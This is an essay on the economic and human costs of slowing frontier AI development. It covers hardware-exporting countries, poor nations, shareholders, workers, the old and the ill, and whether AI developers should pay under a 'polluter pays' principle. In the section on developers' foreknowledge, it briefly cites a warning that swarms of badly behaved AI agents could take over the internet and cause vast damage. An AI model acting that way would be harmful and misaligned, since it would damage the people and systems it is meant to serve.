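South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand are the largest exporters of AI hardware. In the first quarter of 2026, their economies grew on average 4.4 percentage points faster than the IMF had forecast, while the rest of the world grew 0.3 points slower than forecast, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). South Korea grew at an annual rate of 7.5%, against a forecast of 1.8%. Its exports of AI-related goods in January and February were 105% higher than a year before, and Taiwan's were 62% higher, Insurance Business reports.

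These are annualized rates for a single quarter, so the actual changes over those three months were smaller. If both Korean figures are calculated the same way, South Korea's output at the end of the quarter was about 1.4% higher than forecast. That is still a very large surprise for a rich economy, and it happened despite a war that raised the price of the Middle Eastern energy South Korea imports.

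Chip sales depend on how fast data centres expand, so a slowdown would reduce them much more than it would reduce the use of AI. Suppose data centre operators have 100 units of compute and plan to buy 120 this year, 100 to expand and 20 to replace old ones. If a slowdown halves their expansion, they buy 70, which is 42% less, even though their total compute still grows to 150. If they stop expanding, they buy 20.

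The Netherlands and Japan supply the chipmakers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms make many of the materials. Chipmakers order extra machines when they expect sales to grow, so machine orders would drop even if chip sales only levelled off. Both countries are among the world's twenty largest exporters of AI-enabling goods, but they also sell many other goods, so the loss would be a smaller share of their income than of South Korea's or Taiwan's.

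Some kinds of slowdown would barely affect these countries. For example, making a company wait before it uses a new model for research wouldn't cancel its chip orders. Frontier companies probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the rest serves customers and other developers who could carry on. The danger for South Korea and Taiwan is that a slowdown could change expectations. AI companies and cloud providers spend close to $1 trillion a year on the assumption that models will keep improving, and they would order less if they stopped believing it.

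Taiwan also has a strategic interest, because many Taiwanese hope that the world's dependence on their chips deters a Chinese attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. A slowdown probably wouldn't weaken this deterrent much. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. It would still do so if the world bought fewer of them.

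### Rich countries that mostly use AI

Most of Europe, along with Canada and Australia, has little AI investment or profit to lose. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI compute, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026). These countries would mainly lose productivity gains, which they are well placed to make because they have many office jobs and high AI adoption. A study of 12,000 European firms found that adopting AI raised their labour productivity by 4% on average between 2019 and 2024.

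The World Bank reports projections in which AI raises the potential growth of advanced economies in the 2020s from 1.2% a year to between 1.3% and 3.6%. An economy doubles in size in 58 years at 1.2% growth and in 19 years at 3.6%. So an ageing, slow-growing country could lose either a lot of growth or almost none if AI development slowed.

Existing models could probably supply much of this gain. After a workshop in December 2025, IMF staff concluded in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that the economic path depends less on frontier capability alone than on how fast AI spreads and how ready institutions are to absorb it.

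### Would poor countries lose the most?

Countries often grouped together as poor would be exposed to a slowdown in different ways. Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Mexico export AI hardware. Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten countries that received the most foreign investment in data centres in 2025. India and the Philippines sell office work to rich countries, and AI is already reducing demand for it. In South Asia, monthly listings for the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace have fallen by about 20%. A slowdown would reduce the first group's exports and investment in the second, but it might protect the third group's earnings.

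The dispute is mostly about countries that would only use AI. Development institutions disagree sharply about their prospects. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a "lifeline" in the bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). The UN Development Programme fears "a new era of rising inequality between countries", as quoted in the forum post *What will AI do to global inequality*. Someone who agrees with Gill might expect poor countries to lose the most from a slowdown, because they are short of the expertise that AI makes cheap. They have few doctors, agricultural advisers and trained officials, and training enough of them takes a generation.

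AI has already helped people in some developing countries. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecast helped farmers adjust their plans, and some of them saved as much as $560. Kenya's courts used AI to assign more than 10,000 cases to over 1,500 mediators, which helped cut a long backlog. The World Bank finds that generative AI could make workers much more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. It puts only 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, against 14.2% in rich countries. Poor countries are going through their weakest decade of growth in thirty years, so waiting would be hard on them.

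Dollar estimates of AI's economic gains deserve some suspicion. Brookings reports that AI could add $1.2 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, "about 6% of its GDP", but 6% of Africa's roughly $3 trillion output at market exchange rates is under $200 billion.

A bigger problem with using the World Bank's evidence against a slowdown is that nearly all of it comes from AI that already exists. Forecasting the monsoon and matching court cases to mediators don't need a frontier model. Gill himself says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers". Small models also keep improving without frontier-sized training runs. Stanford HAI reports that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A pause that applied only to frontier models would let this kind of progress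 continue.

People who think poor countries would lose little point to what stops them using the models they could have today:

- **Connection.** In low-income countries 23% of people use the internet, against 94% in high-income ones. Closing the gap by 2030 would cost $2.6 to $2.8 trillion, according to UN figures that Danish (2026), in *AI and the Global South*, a paper for an organisation of developing countries called the South Centre, reports.
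- **Power and schooling.** In Sub-Saharan Africa nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity, and almost nine in ten ten-year-olds can't read a simple text.
- **Readiness.** An internet user in a rich country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although jobs in rich countries are only three times as exposed to AI. The types of work people do can't explain most of that difference.

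*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), uses a model of the world economy to estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. It finds that better access and preparation would narrow the gap but not close it. In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, the economist Daniel Björkegren distinguishes basic AI, which retrieves existing knowledge, from advanced AI, which can do knowledge work. He expects advanced AI to bring smaller returns in poor countries because they have fewer knowledge workers, fewer digital records and less of the equipment needed to put plans into practice.

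These obstacles might weaken as models improve, which is the best reason to think that the frontier matters to poor countries. In a Kenyan trial, an AI business adviser helped owners whose firms were already doing well but hurt owners of weaker firms, who tended to follow its generic advice. A more capable adviser might have asked about the shop before giving advice. Better models could also handle more local languages and talk to people who can't read. The World Bank expects AI to affect about 25% of employment in low- and middle-income countries by 2035 if progress is moderate, and more than half if AI becomes able to do manual work in factories and on farms. Most people in poor countries do manual work, which small models from 2026 can't do.

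### Would a slowdown help poor countries catch up?

A slowdown might also give poor countries time to build what they lack, depending on what determines how far they lag behind rich countries. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving also published, compares the world economy to the Tour de France, where a thirty-second gap becomes a growing distance when the leader starts downhill, even if everyone pedals equally hard. In the post's central scenario, late adoption of AI leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been.

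If a poor country reaches each income level *L* years after the rich world, and rich-world incomes grow at a rate *g*, the poor country's income is e^(−*gL*) times the rich world's. With a lag of 20 years, its income is 67% of the rich world's if growth is 2%, and 14% if growth is 10%.

If a slowdown sets the rich world back by one year, a poor country that is 20 years behind eventually loses the same percentage of its income, but the loss comes 20 years later. If the poor country used those 20 years to cut its lag to 19, it would lose nothing.

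Poor countries would still have to pay for power lines and teacher training during a slowdown, though, and public debt leaves many governments little to spend, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026). Rich countries would also keep adopting existing models. In the World Bank's most likely scenario, the gap between rich and poor countries in the share of people using AI widens from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035 because use grows faster in rich countries, and a pause at the frontier would do little to change that. The Bank's most optimistic case for poor countries, in which they close the gap by 2055, depends on how fast they adopt AI. Extra time would mainly help governments that are already building the capacity to use it. Only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had published a national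 AI strategy by mid-2026.

Poor countries probably wouldn't lose the most from a slowdown of a year or two, at least in monetary terms. They would be more likely to in a halt lasting a decade, because without the halt more of them could be using new frontier AI by then.

### How the ranking changes

The table below shows three measures of what a strict one-year slowdown might cost each group. Most rows use the highest gains in the World Bank's projections, 2.4 points of extra growth a year for advanced economies and 0.8 for developing ones, and treat all of that growth as dependent on new models. The row for hardware exporters counts only exports. It subtracts the 4.4 points by which they beat the IMF's forecasts, as if that boost would have lasted a full year. Output and population figures are rounded.

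| | Yearly output | Share lost | Dollars lost | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $32 trillion | 2.4% | $770 billion | $2,200 |
| Other rich countries | $37 trillion | 2.4% | $890 billion | $1,300 |
| South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia, Thailand | $4 trillion | 4.4% | $180 billion | $1,000 |
| China | $20 trillion | 0.8% | $160 billion | $110 |
| Low-income countries | $0.6 trillion | 0.8% | $5 billion | $7 |

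These are close to upper limits. In the World Bank's least optimistic projection, the loss in rich countries is 0.1% instead of 2.4%.

The United States would lose far more in dollars than any other country, and the hardware exporters would lose the largest share of their income. Low-income countries would lose the least in dollars and tie for the smallest loss as a share of income. But the World Bank's projections assume that adoption stays at current rates, and people who think AI is vital for poor countries expect them to adopt it faster, so the table can't show whether those people are right.

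A dollar also matters more to a poorer person, and how much more depends on γ, Jones's measure of how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, losing the same percentage of income hurts everyone equally, so on these figures the average American is hurt three times as much as the average person in a low-income country. When γ is 2, the person in the low-income country is hurt more than thirty times as much as the American, who is about a hundred times richer. The two are hurt equally when γ is about 1.24, or about 1.7 if low-income countries would lose only a tenth of what the table shows. Economists often use values between 1 and 2, so who loses most can depend on the choice of γ.

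Income figures also leave out much of what poor countries hope to get from AI. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If frontier AI were going to produce a vaccine that halved that number, a one-year delay would lead to about 300,000 more deaths and barely change any country's GDP. Delivering a vaccine takes refrigerators and nurses, but families don't need broadband to benefit from it. Nobody knows whether such a discovery is close, or how much of the work existing models could do.

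## Which people within countries would lose

Investors would probably lose first from a slowdown, because share prices can drop within hours of an announcement. Workers and consumers would feel the effects over years, and some workers might be better off. People who are old or seriously ill could die if AI would otherwise have produced a cure in time.

### Shareholders and pension savers

American households held a record 33% of their wealth in shares at the end of 2025, up from about 27% at the height of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). That figure covers shares of every kind. If about 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, roughly 13% of household wealth depends on AI, not the 33% sometimes quoted.

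There are few public estimates of how a slowdown would affect share prices. One comes from a model that a private investor, worried about his own portfolio, published in May 2026. In his scenario, an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI improves at a fifth of its normal speed. After the limits end, AI improves at half the speed it would have without regulation.

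In this scenario, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 28% immediately and is still down 18% a year later. Chipmakers initially lose 56% of their value, the big cloud companies 34% and the frontier AI laboratories 69%. Shares in companies with little connection to AI fall 12% and recover almost fully within a year. The length of the pause makes little difference, as the index falls 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year pause. Most of the loss probably comes from investors expecting slower progress after the pause.

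The scenario assumes that by 2028 investors will expect economic growth to reach 30% a year by 2040, with AI revenue of $200 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces today. If they expect less, share prices will have less far to fall. The model's raw estimate is that AI companies would lose $840 trillion in value, more than eleven times what the investor assumes the whole market is worth, so the 28% depends heavily on how he scales that estimate down. AI shares might also crash without any slowdown, in which case the loss would not be a cost of the slowdown.

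The table shows how a 28% fall in share prices would affect American households. It combines the $67.8 trillion of shares they held at the end of 2025 with ownership figures from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all household stock | Average holding | Loss if prices fall 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 87.3% | $4.4 million | $1.2 million |
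| Next 40% | 11.6% | $150,000 | $41,000 |
| Bottom half | 1.1% | $11,000 | $3,000 |

The ranking is by wealth instead of income, so a retired couple with large savings and a small income counts as rich. The figures are approximate because the Federal Reserve divides national totals among households using a survey it runs every three years, and estimates the split for other quarters, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*.

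The table probably understates what the lower groups hold, because retirement savings are less concentrated than other shares. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest 0.1% of households own about a fifth of all household stock, but the richest 1% hold only about 12% of the money in defined-contribution pensions. The value of each worker's account in these plans rises and falls with the market, so someone who retires or loses a job just after a crash may have to sell investments at low prices. In a defined-benefit plan, the employer promises a fixed pension, so a crash first hurts the employer, or taxpayers if the employer is a government.

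People who own no shares could still lose. Axios reports that American growth relies more and more on spending by the wealthy, who feel rich because their shares have risen. If they cut back, waiters and shop assistants would lose work. Borrowers might gain, though. In the investor's scenario, interest rates reach 11% in 2029 without a pause but 7% with one, because AI companies borrow less during a pause.

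### Builders, power companies and data-centre towns

The five largest American cloud companies will probably invest $800 billion this year and $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Morgan Stanley forecasts in the Policy Center for the New South's *AI Exacerbates the Impacts of K-Shaped Developments in the World* (2026). If a slowdown held 2027 spending at this year's level, suppliers would lose $300 billion of expected orders, nearly 1% of American output. American builders and electricians would lose only part of that, because much of the money buys chips made abroad.

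Electricians who leave data centres might struggle to find other work quickly. The Policy Center reports that the AI part of the American economy grew by 31% in the first quarter of 2026, while the rest grew by 0.1%. Industries that are barely growing won't need many of the people who would lose their jobs if construction suddenly stopped.

A town would lose most if work stopped on a half-built site, because a data centre employs many builders for a year or two but few staff once it is running. Finished sites would stay open to run existing models, and would keep paying whatever local taxes they pay now. Nearby households might gain if demand for electricity grew more slowly. But if the power company has already built plants and lines for data centres that never open, it may try to recover the cost by raising other customers' bills.

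### Workers

Whether workers gain from a delay depends mostly on whether AI replaces their work or helps them do it. Suppose a call centre has ten staff who each handle 100 calls a day, and AI raises that to 125. If the centre still gets 1,000 calls a day, it needs only eight people. If cheaper service brings in 1,250, all ten keep their jobs and may earn more. A slowdown would help the two who would have lost their jobs in the first case, and it would delay any raise in the second.

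The best evidence of what has happened so far comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

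Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% over the same period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. Using records of what people ask Claude to do in each occupation, the economists also found that youth employment fell where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. Employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it as an aid, especially for experienced staff.

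Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Economists at Google and other critics disputed the finding as soon as the first version came out in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The main rival explanation is the rise in interest rates from 2022, which hit many of the same industries.

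A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other studies that found similar falls in hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing slightly weakens the case that AI is the cause, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. But the gap in the payroll data widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI probably caused some of the gap, though nobody has shown how much.

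Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm that may hold AI shares, argue that the effect is much larger. They estimate that the sectors most exposed to AI have 2.9 million fewer jobs than their pre-pandemic trend predicted, and they forecast that AI will eventually eliminate about 20 million American jobs. Their method could attribute the effects of other events since 2020 to AI, so the payroll comparison is more convincing.

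Their model also gives a reason to doubt that slowing the frontier would save many jobs. In it, AI can do only up to a fixed share of each job, even as AI improves. How fast AI replaces workers depends mostly on how fast firms reorganise around the tools they already have, and a pause on new AI models wouldn't stop that. A slowdown would protect more jobs if the next AI models could do work that today's can't, or if employers are leaving posts empty because they expect better AI soon.

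People who expect rapid automation should expect a larger benefit for these workers, at least for a while. Lifland expects a waiting period to add only a few months, but even that would give someone about to be replaced several more months of salary, and it might let a few people keep working until they retire.

Workers who benefit from AI would lose some future pay rises, though so far they have received little of the gain from AI. Verschuere and Cameron find that in the sectors most exposed to AI, wages have grown more slowly than productivity. Labour's share of American business output has fallen to 54.1%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Policy Center for the New South. AI is only one possible cause.

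### Consumers

Nearly half of American workers now use AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. If a slowdown left existing models in use, these people would only have to wait longer for something better or cheaper. A student who already has a good AI tutor would lose less than someone whose language or disability today's models handle badly.

People who never use a chatbot could also lose if AI would have made other things cheaper. Verschuere and Cameron project that it will eventually lower American prices by 7% to 8%. A household that spends $80,000 a year would then save about $6,000 a year, so delaying the full effect by one year would cost it about $6,000 once. They also find that consumers aren't yet receiving the gain, because the companies that sell AI and the firms that buy it keep most of it until competition forces prices down. A slowdown would therefore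 mostly reduce profits in the first year or two.

The savings would not go equally to everyone. In the same model, AI can automate about 75% of customer service and 68% of information, technology and finance, but only 12% of construction. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on rent, which AI might barely reduce.

### The old and the ill

Bostrom has made the most detailed argument that delay would lead to more deaths. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to a risky operation on a patient whose severe heart disease will eventually be fatal without it. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and stop ageing, many of those who died during a delay would otherwise have lived for centuries.

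Delaying AI that would defeat ageing would harm only the people who die between the date it would have arrived and the later date when it does. If a slowdown moved its arrival from 2032 to 2034, that would be up to about 124 million people. If it would have arrived in 2060, a two-year delay would harm almost none of today's 85-year-olds, because almost all of them will have died by then, and today's 50-year-olds would be most at risk. Treatments would also take time to test and manufacture, so even on Bostrom's assumptions the number would be lower.

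Bostrom calculates how long a person who cares only about living longer should want to wait. His basic formula for the best delay is:

**t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]**

Here *p* is the chance that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone, and *r* is how fast safety research reduces that chance. The yearly risk of dying is *m₀* before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one. Bostrom sets these at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400, to match his assumptions about life expectancy. The formula gives the delay beyond which more waiting would add more risk of ordinary death than it removes from AI. If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, the person should want no delay.

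Changing *m₀* shows how much age and health affect the best delay. The table gives that delay for people with different life expectancies, under two assumptions about risk. The 40-year row matches Bostrom's published results, and the other rows use his formula.

| Years left without superintelligence | Risk starts at 20% and halves every year | Risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year |
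|---|---|---|
| 5 | no delay | no delay |
| 10 | 8 months | 4 months |
| 20 | 1.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 2.6 years | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 3.2 years | 12.7 years |

A healthy 25-year-old and a cancer patient should therefore want very different policies, even if they agree on the facts. In the second case, the patient with five years to live should accept a 50% chance of human extinction today, while the 25-year-old should want to wait more than a decade. The numbers are rough, partly because the formula treats each person's yearly risk of death as constant, when it actually rises with age.

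The best length of delay also depends heavily on what people value. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, Bostrom's average person should want no delay, with no other adjustments. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best choice is again no delay.

Bostrom also argues from fairness that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should want a shorter delay, because people who are poor or in pain have less to lose from a gamble, and poor people tend to die sooner. The opposite follows if people who reach about seventy have had a full life and gain little from more years, because the young then have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining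 year in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom prefers a short pause just before wide release because researchers could then study the real system, and a few months might make it much safer. Gan finds instead that early months of delay help most, but notes that the order could reverse if stronger models make safety research more productive. If Bostrom is right, the old and the ill should prefer a short late pause to a long early one.

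The strongest objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it leaves out everyone who might be born later, whose lives extinction would also prevent. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* sets out this reasoning to dispute it, and gives Bostrom's earlier estimate that the future could hold far more than 10²³ human lives. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 100 billion lives, about twelve times the number of people now alive. That is why Bostrom's earlier work could favour very long delays.

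The essay replies that the original argument was about risks that would destroy all intelligent life, whereas AI that replaced humanity might itself survive. That won't reassure anyone who cares specifically about humans. A better reason to doubt the original argument is that few people value a possible life in the distant future as much as a neighbour's life today. But someone who values the future life less can still think that human extinction would be much worse than eight billion separate deaths, and so want a longer delay than Bostrom's formula gives.

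Bostrom's critics also doubt that the old and the ill would choose to gamble on superintelligence. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a small risk of human extinction. Many care about what happens after they die, and an 80-year-old may put her grandchildren's safety above her own extra years. Bostrom answers that concern for family roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents to live. Häggström replies that this argument covers only people alive today, and that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

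Bostrom's argument shows that a slowdown could harm some people alive today far more than a financial loss would. It is a much weaker guide to how long the delay should be, because the answer depends heavily on how much people value later generations. It also matters little for a delay of a few weeks unless superintelligence is close.

### How the groups compare

The sizes in this table come from very different methods, so they can't be added together.

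| Group | Effect of a slowdown | Size, where known | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth of households | Lose | About $1.2 million each in one investor's scenario of a strict two-year pause | Strong on who owns shares, weak on how far prices would fall |
| Other shareholders and pension savers | Lose less | About $41,000 for the next 40% of households and $3,000 for the bottom half, in the same scenario | As above |
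| Builders, power companies and data-centre towns | Lose | Part of $300 billion if cloud companies' spending stops growing in 2027 | Moderate on planned spending, weak on local effects |
| Young workers in jobs AI can do | Probably gain | Unknown; their employment is already 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs | Moderate on the gap, weak on its cause and on whether a slowdown would narrow it |
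| Workers whom AI helps | Probably lose | Unknown, probably small so far | Moderate on employment, weak on pay |
| Consumers | Lose, mostly later | Up to about $6,000 once for a household spending $80,000, if delay lasts a year | Weak; one forecast |
| The old and the seriously ill | May lose years of life | Up to 62 million deaths for each year of delay, if AI would have ended ageing and disease | Very weak on whether and when AI would do so |
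| The young and healthy | May gain from waiting | Best delay of about 3 to 13 years for someone with 60 years left | Very weak; depends on guesses about risk |

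## Should those who create the risk pay?

Under the contribution principle, those who created a risk should pay to reduce it, in proportion to how much of it they created. In climate debates people call this "polluter pays". Most of the people who would lose from a slowdown endanger nobody, but the companies that train frontier models arguably do endanger people, so it seems natural that they should pay.

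### The argument

The philosopher Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), starts from a rule that parents everywhere teach their children, which is to clean up their own mess. One reason for the rule is incentive, because people who must pay for their messes won't make any that cost more than they are worth. The other is fairness, and Shue's argument for it has five premises:

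1. A party does something that imposes costs on other people.
2. Those people have not agreed to bear them.
3. The party keeps the benefits, so it becomes better off in a way that makes others worse off.
4. It has therefore created an inequality, or widened one, by its own decision alone.
5. People whom someone has put at a disadvantage in this way are entitled to have equality restored.

The party must therefore carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the unfair advantage it took. The fifth premise rests on an idea about respect, that someone who tells you "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" is treating you as a servant.

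An AI company could dispute the premise that it has caused harm, since most of the harm people fear hasn't happened. It could also dispute the premise that it alone benefits, since other people enjoy its products. It would struggle to argue that the rest of the world consented to the risk, because most people were never asked.

Simon Caney's *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005) distinguishes two versions of "polluter pays". In the micro-version, an actor pays for a particular harm that it caused. In the macro-version, actors who together cause a harm each pay in proportion to their contribution. Climate change needs the macro-version, because nobody can trace a given drought to a given power station. The European Union's 2004 directive on environmental liability applies only the micro-version.

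Shue and Caney also measure the debt differently. Shue's minimum depends on what the offender gained, while Caney's version depends on how much the offender polluted. An AI company that has lost money on every model it has trained has arguably taken little advantage of anyone, so Shue's minimum might be close to zero, but the company may have created as much risk as a profitable rival.

Caney also argues that the principle is incomplete without a theory of what people are entitled to do. Nobody can say that a country has emitted too much without knowing how much it was allowed to emit. Applying the principle to AI similarly requires a limit on how much risk a developer may impose on strangers, and governments haven't agreed on one.

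### Three objections from the climate debate

People have been burning coal on a large scale for more than two hundred years. Critics of the contribution principle object that many of the polluters are dead, that most of them could not have known about the damage, and that their descendants never chose to cause it.

Shue argues that countries should pay for pollution caused by people who have since died, because their current citizens still benefit from the industrialisation that produced it. A child born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better medical care and schooling than one born in Bangladesh, largely because Belgium had industrialised. Caney replies that charging people for what they inherited is a different principle from making polluters pay, since a person can benefit from pollution without causing any. He also doubts that the Belgian benefited, because without industrialisation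 different couples would have had different children and this particular Belgian would never have been born.

Almost everyone who has built a frontier model is alive, and the leading companies are still in business, so this objection barely applies to AI today. It could become relevant if a company went bankrupt before anyone made it pay, or if a slowdown lasted for decades.

Shue argues that people can be held responsible for harm they couldn't foresee, but not punished for it. It would be unfair to make a Victorian factory owner pay double or triple damages for such harm, but fair to make him cover the harm itself. Caney objects that the owner would still face a bill he had no way of expecting, and that Shue considers only the victims' side. Caney would therefore charge polluters only for excess emissions since 1990, by which time they could no longer claim ignorance.

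Frontier developers are much less able to plead ignorance of the risk than some early contributors, such as the engineers who designed graphics chips for video games long before anyone trained language models on them. Amodei wrote in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Axios reported that Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

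Treating such warnings as evidence against the people who give them would give companies a reason to keep quiet. Caney's test avoids this because it depends on what someone could reasonably have known, so a company gains nothing by staying silent. A developer who sincerely thinks the danger is tiny is a harder case. Caney mentions a possible reply for climate, that people who had some reason to suspect harm should have taken precautions and are at fault if they didn't. This reply fits AI better, because today's developers have heard the warnings from their own colleagues.

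Caney takes most seriously the complaint that descendants did not choose what their ancestors did. If a family sent a boy to Eton several generations ago, he says, nobody should give his great-great-great-grandson a worse education to even things out. AI has no such descendants yet, but some living people could make a similar complaint. If the US government paid from taxes, voters who had campaigned against AI would pay too. If the companies paid, some of the money would come from people whose pension funds bought AI shares without asking them. The pension savers' complaint is weaker because they would have shared in the profits, which is a reason to charge companies before taxpayers.

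### Paying for harm that hasn't happened

By 2005 climate change was already doing damage. The worst harm from frontier AI is only a possibility, and Shue's principle is about advantages that someone has already taken.

One answer is that imposing a serious risk on people wrongs them even if they escape unhurt, as when someone fires a gun across a crowded square and misses. That may be right, but it doesn't settle how much a developer should pay. If a training run carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion of damage, its expected cost is $10 billion. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is $1 trillion. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ at least a hundredfold, and in the worst case nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A developer can address that kind of risk only beforehand, by reducing it.

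Caney's account of climate costs calls the cost of giving up a harmful activity a mitigation burden, and the cost of coping with its effects an adaptation burden. The cost of a slowdown is a mitigation burden, while adaptation burdens include what hospitals, banks and software firms now spend to protect themselves from AI agents. Lawyers who sued OpenAI over the July breach accused it of "externalizing the harms" of its decisions, meaning that it left others to bear them. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) explains that the phrase alluded to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. Adaptation costs are much easier to charge to someone, because the people who bear them have records of what they spent.

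### Does a slowdown already make developers pay?

The burden of mitigation consists of forgone benefits. When a company postpones a model, it is the first to lose revenue, so it pays part of what it owes without anyone having to collect the money. The contribution principle, which holds that those who create a risk should pay to reduce it, is therefore easier to apply to a slowdown than to flood defences, which someone has to build and fund.

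Other people would lose too. If the earlier estimates for a strict one-year slowdown are roughly right, the groups of countries they cover would lose about $2 trillion, just over half of it outside the United States and China. Covering that share would cost frontier developers around $1.1 trillion, more than the five largest American cloud companies will probably invest this year.

Whether developers owe compensation for benefits delayed by a slowdown depends on why the slowdown is necessary. If they had learned to control their models before making them so capable, nobody would need to slow down, so a Kenyan farmer's wait for a better AI crop adviser is part of the harm they caused. On the other hand, no developer was obliged to supply the crop adviser, just as a bakery that closes to repair a dangerous oven doesn't owe its customers for the bread they would have bought.

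The bakery comparison seems right for benefits that arrive late, which are most of what poor countries would lose. If so, the contribution principle can justify making developers bear their own losses, but it gives the farmer no claim against them. The case for helping him would need another reason, such as his poverty.

AI developers also benefit others, which complicates the case for making them pay. In the climate debate, defenders of rich countries argue that poor countries gained medicines and technology from industrialisation. Shue replies that the poor mostly had to pay for these, often by going into debt, so the rich have already been compensated. This reply is less convincing for AI, because most chatbot users pay nothing and open-weight models are free.

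The benefits a developer brings to some people don't reduce what it owes to others it harms. A drug company that poisons a town's water can't subtract the value of curing its patients from what it owes the town. The benefits matter earlier, when a government decides how much risk to allow. A developer that stayed within a limit set this way would owe nothing, but one that exceeded it couldn't use the benefits to its customers to reduce what it owed.

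### Who in the supply chain contributed?

Climate negotiators usually treat countries as the polluters. Caney points out that individuals, companies and international institutions also contribute, and that charging only states needs a justification, such as that each state permitted its companies' emissions. He expects the full answer to involve several kinds of actor. The full answer for AI also involves several kinds, but companies are far easier to look at directly because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers.

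| Contributor | What it adds to the risk | What it could do instead | Case for charging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | Decide what to train, how fast, and with what safeguards | Test longer, slow down or stop | Strong |
| Investors and cloud companies | Supply money and compute, and often press for speed | Attach safety conditions | Moderate |
| Chip makers | Supply hardware that also has many harmless uses | Track chips or refuse some sales | Weak to moderate |
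| Ordinary users | Supply revenue | Very little individually | Weak |
| Governments | Permit the work, and sometimes promote it | Set limits | Strong where they reject workable limits |

The ratings reflect each party's control over the danger, its knowledge and its gains. Investors rank above chip makers because they can influence a laboratory's decisions, as they reportedly did with the length of Anthropic's waiting period.

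Dividing the costs among the laboratories is harder than ranking the groups, because AI risk has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Compute is the obvious substitute, but two laboratories that use the same amount may create very different risks if only one guards its test environments properly. A levy on compute would charge both the same and give neither a reason to be careful. A levy based on carelessness would require inspectors inside the companies, which is close to what Amodei proposes for other reasons.

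Charging everyone in the chain would also mean charging twice for the same risk, once for making the chip and again for using it. Charging only the laboratories, which have the most control, would be simpler. Some of the cost would still reach investors through lower returns and chip makers through fewer orders.

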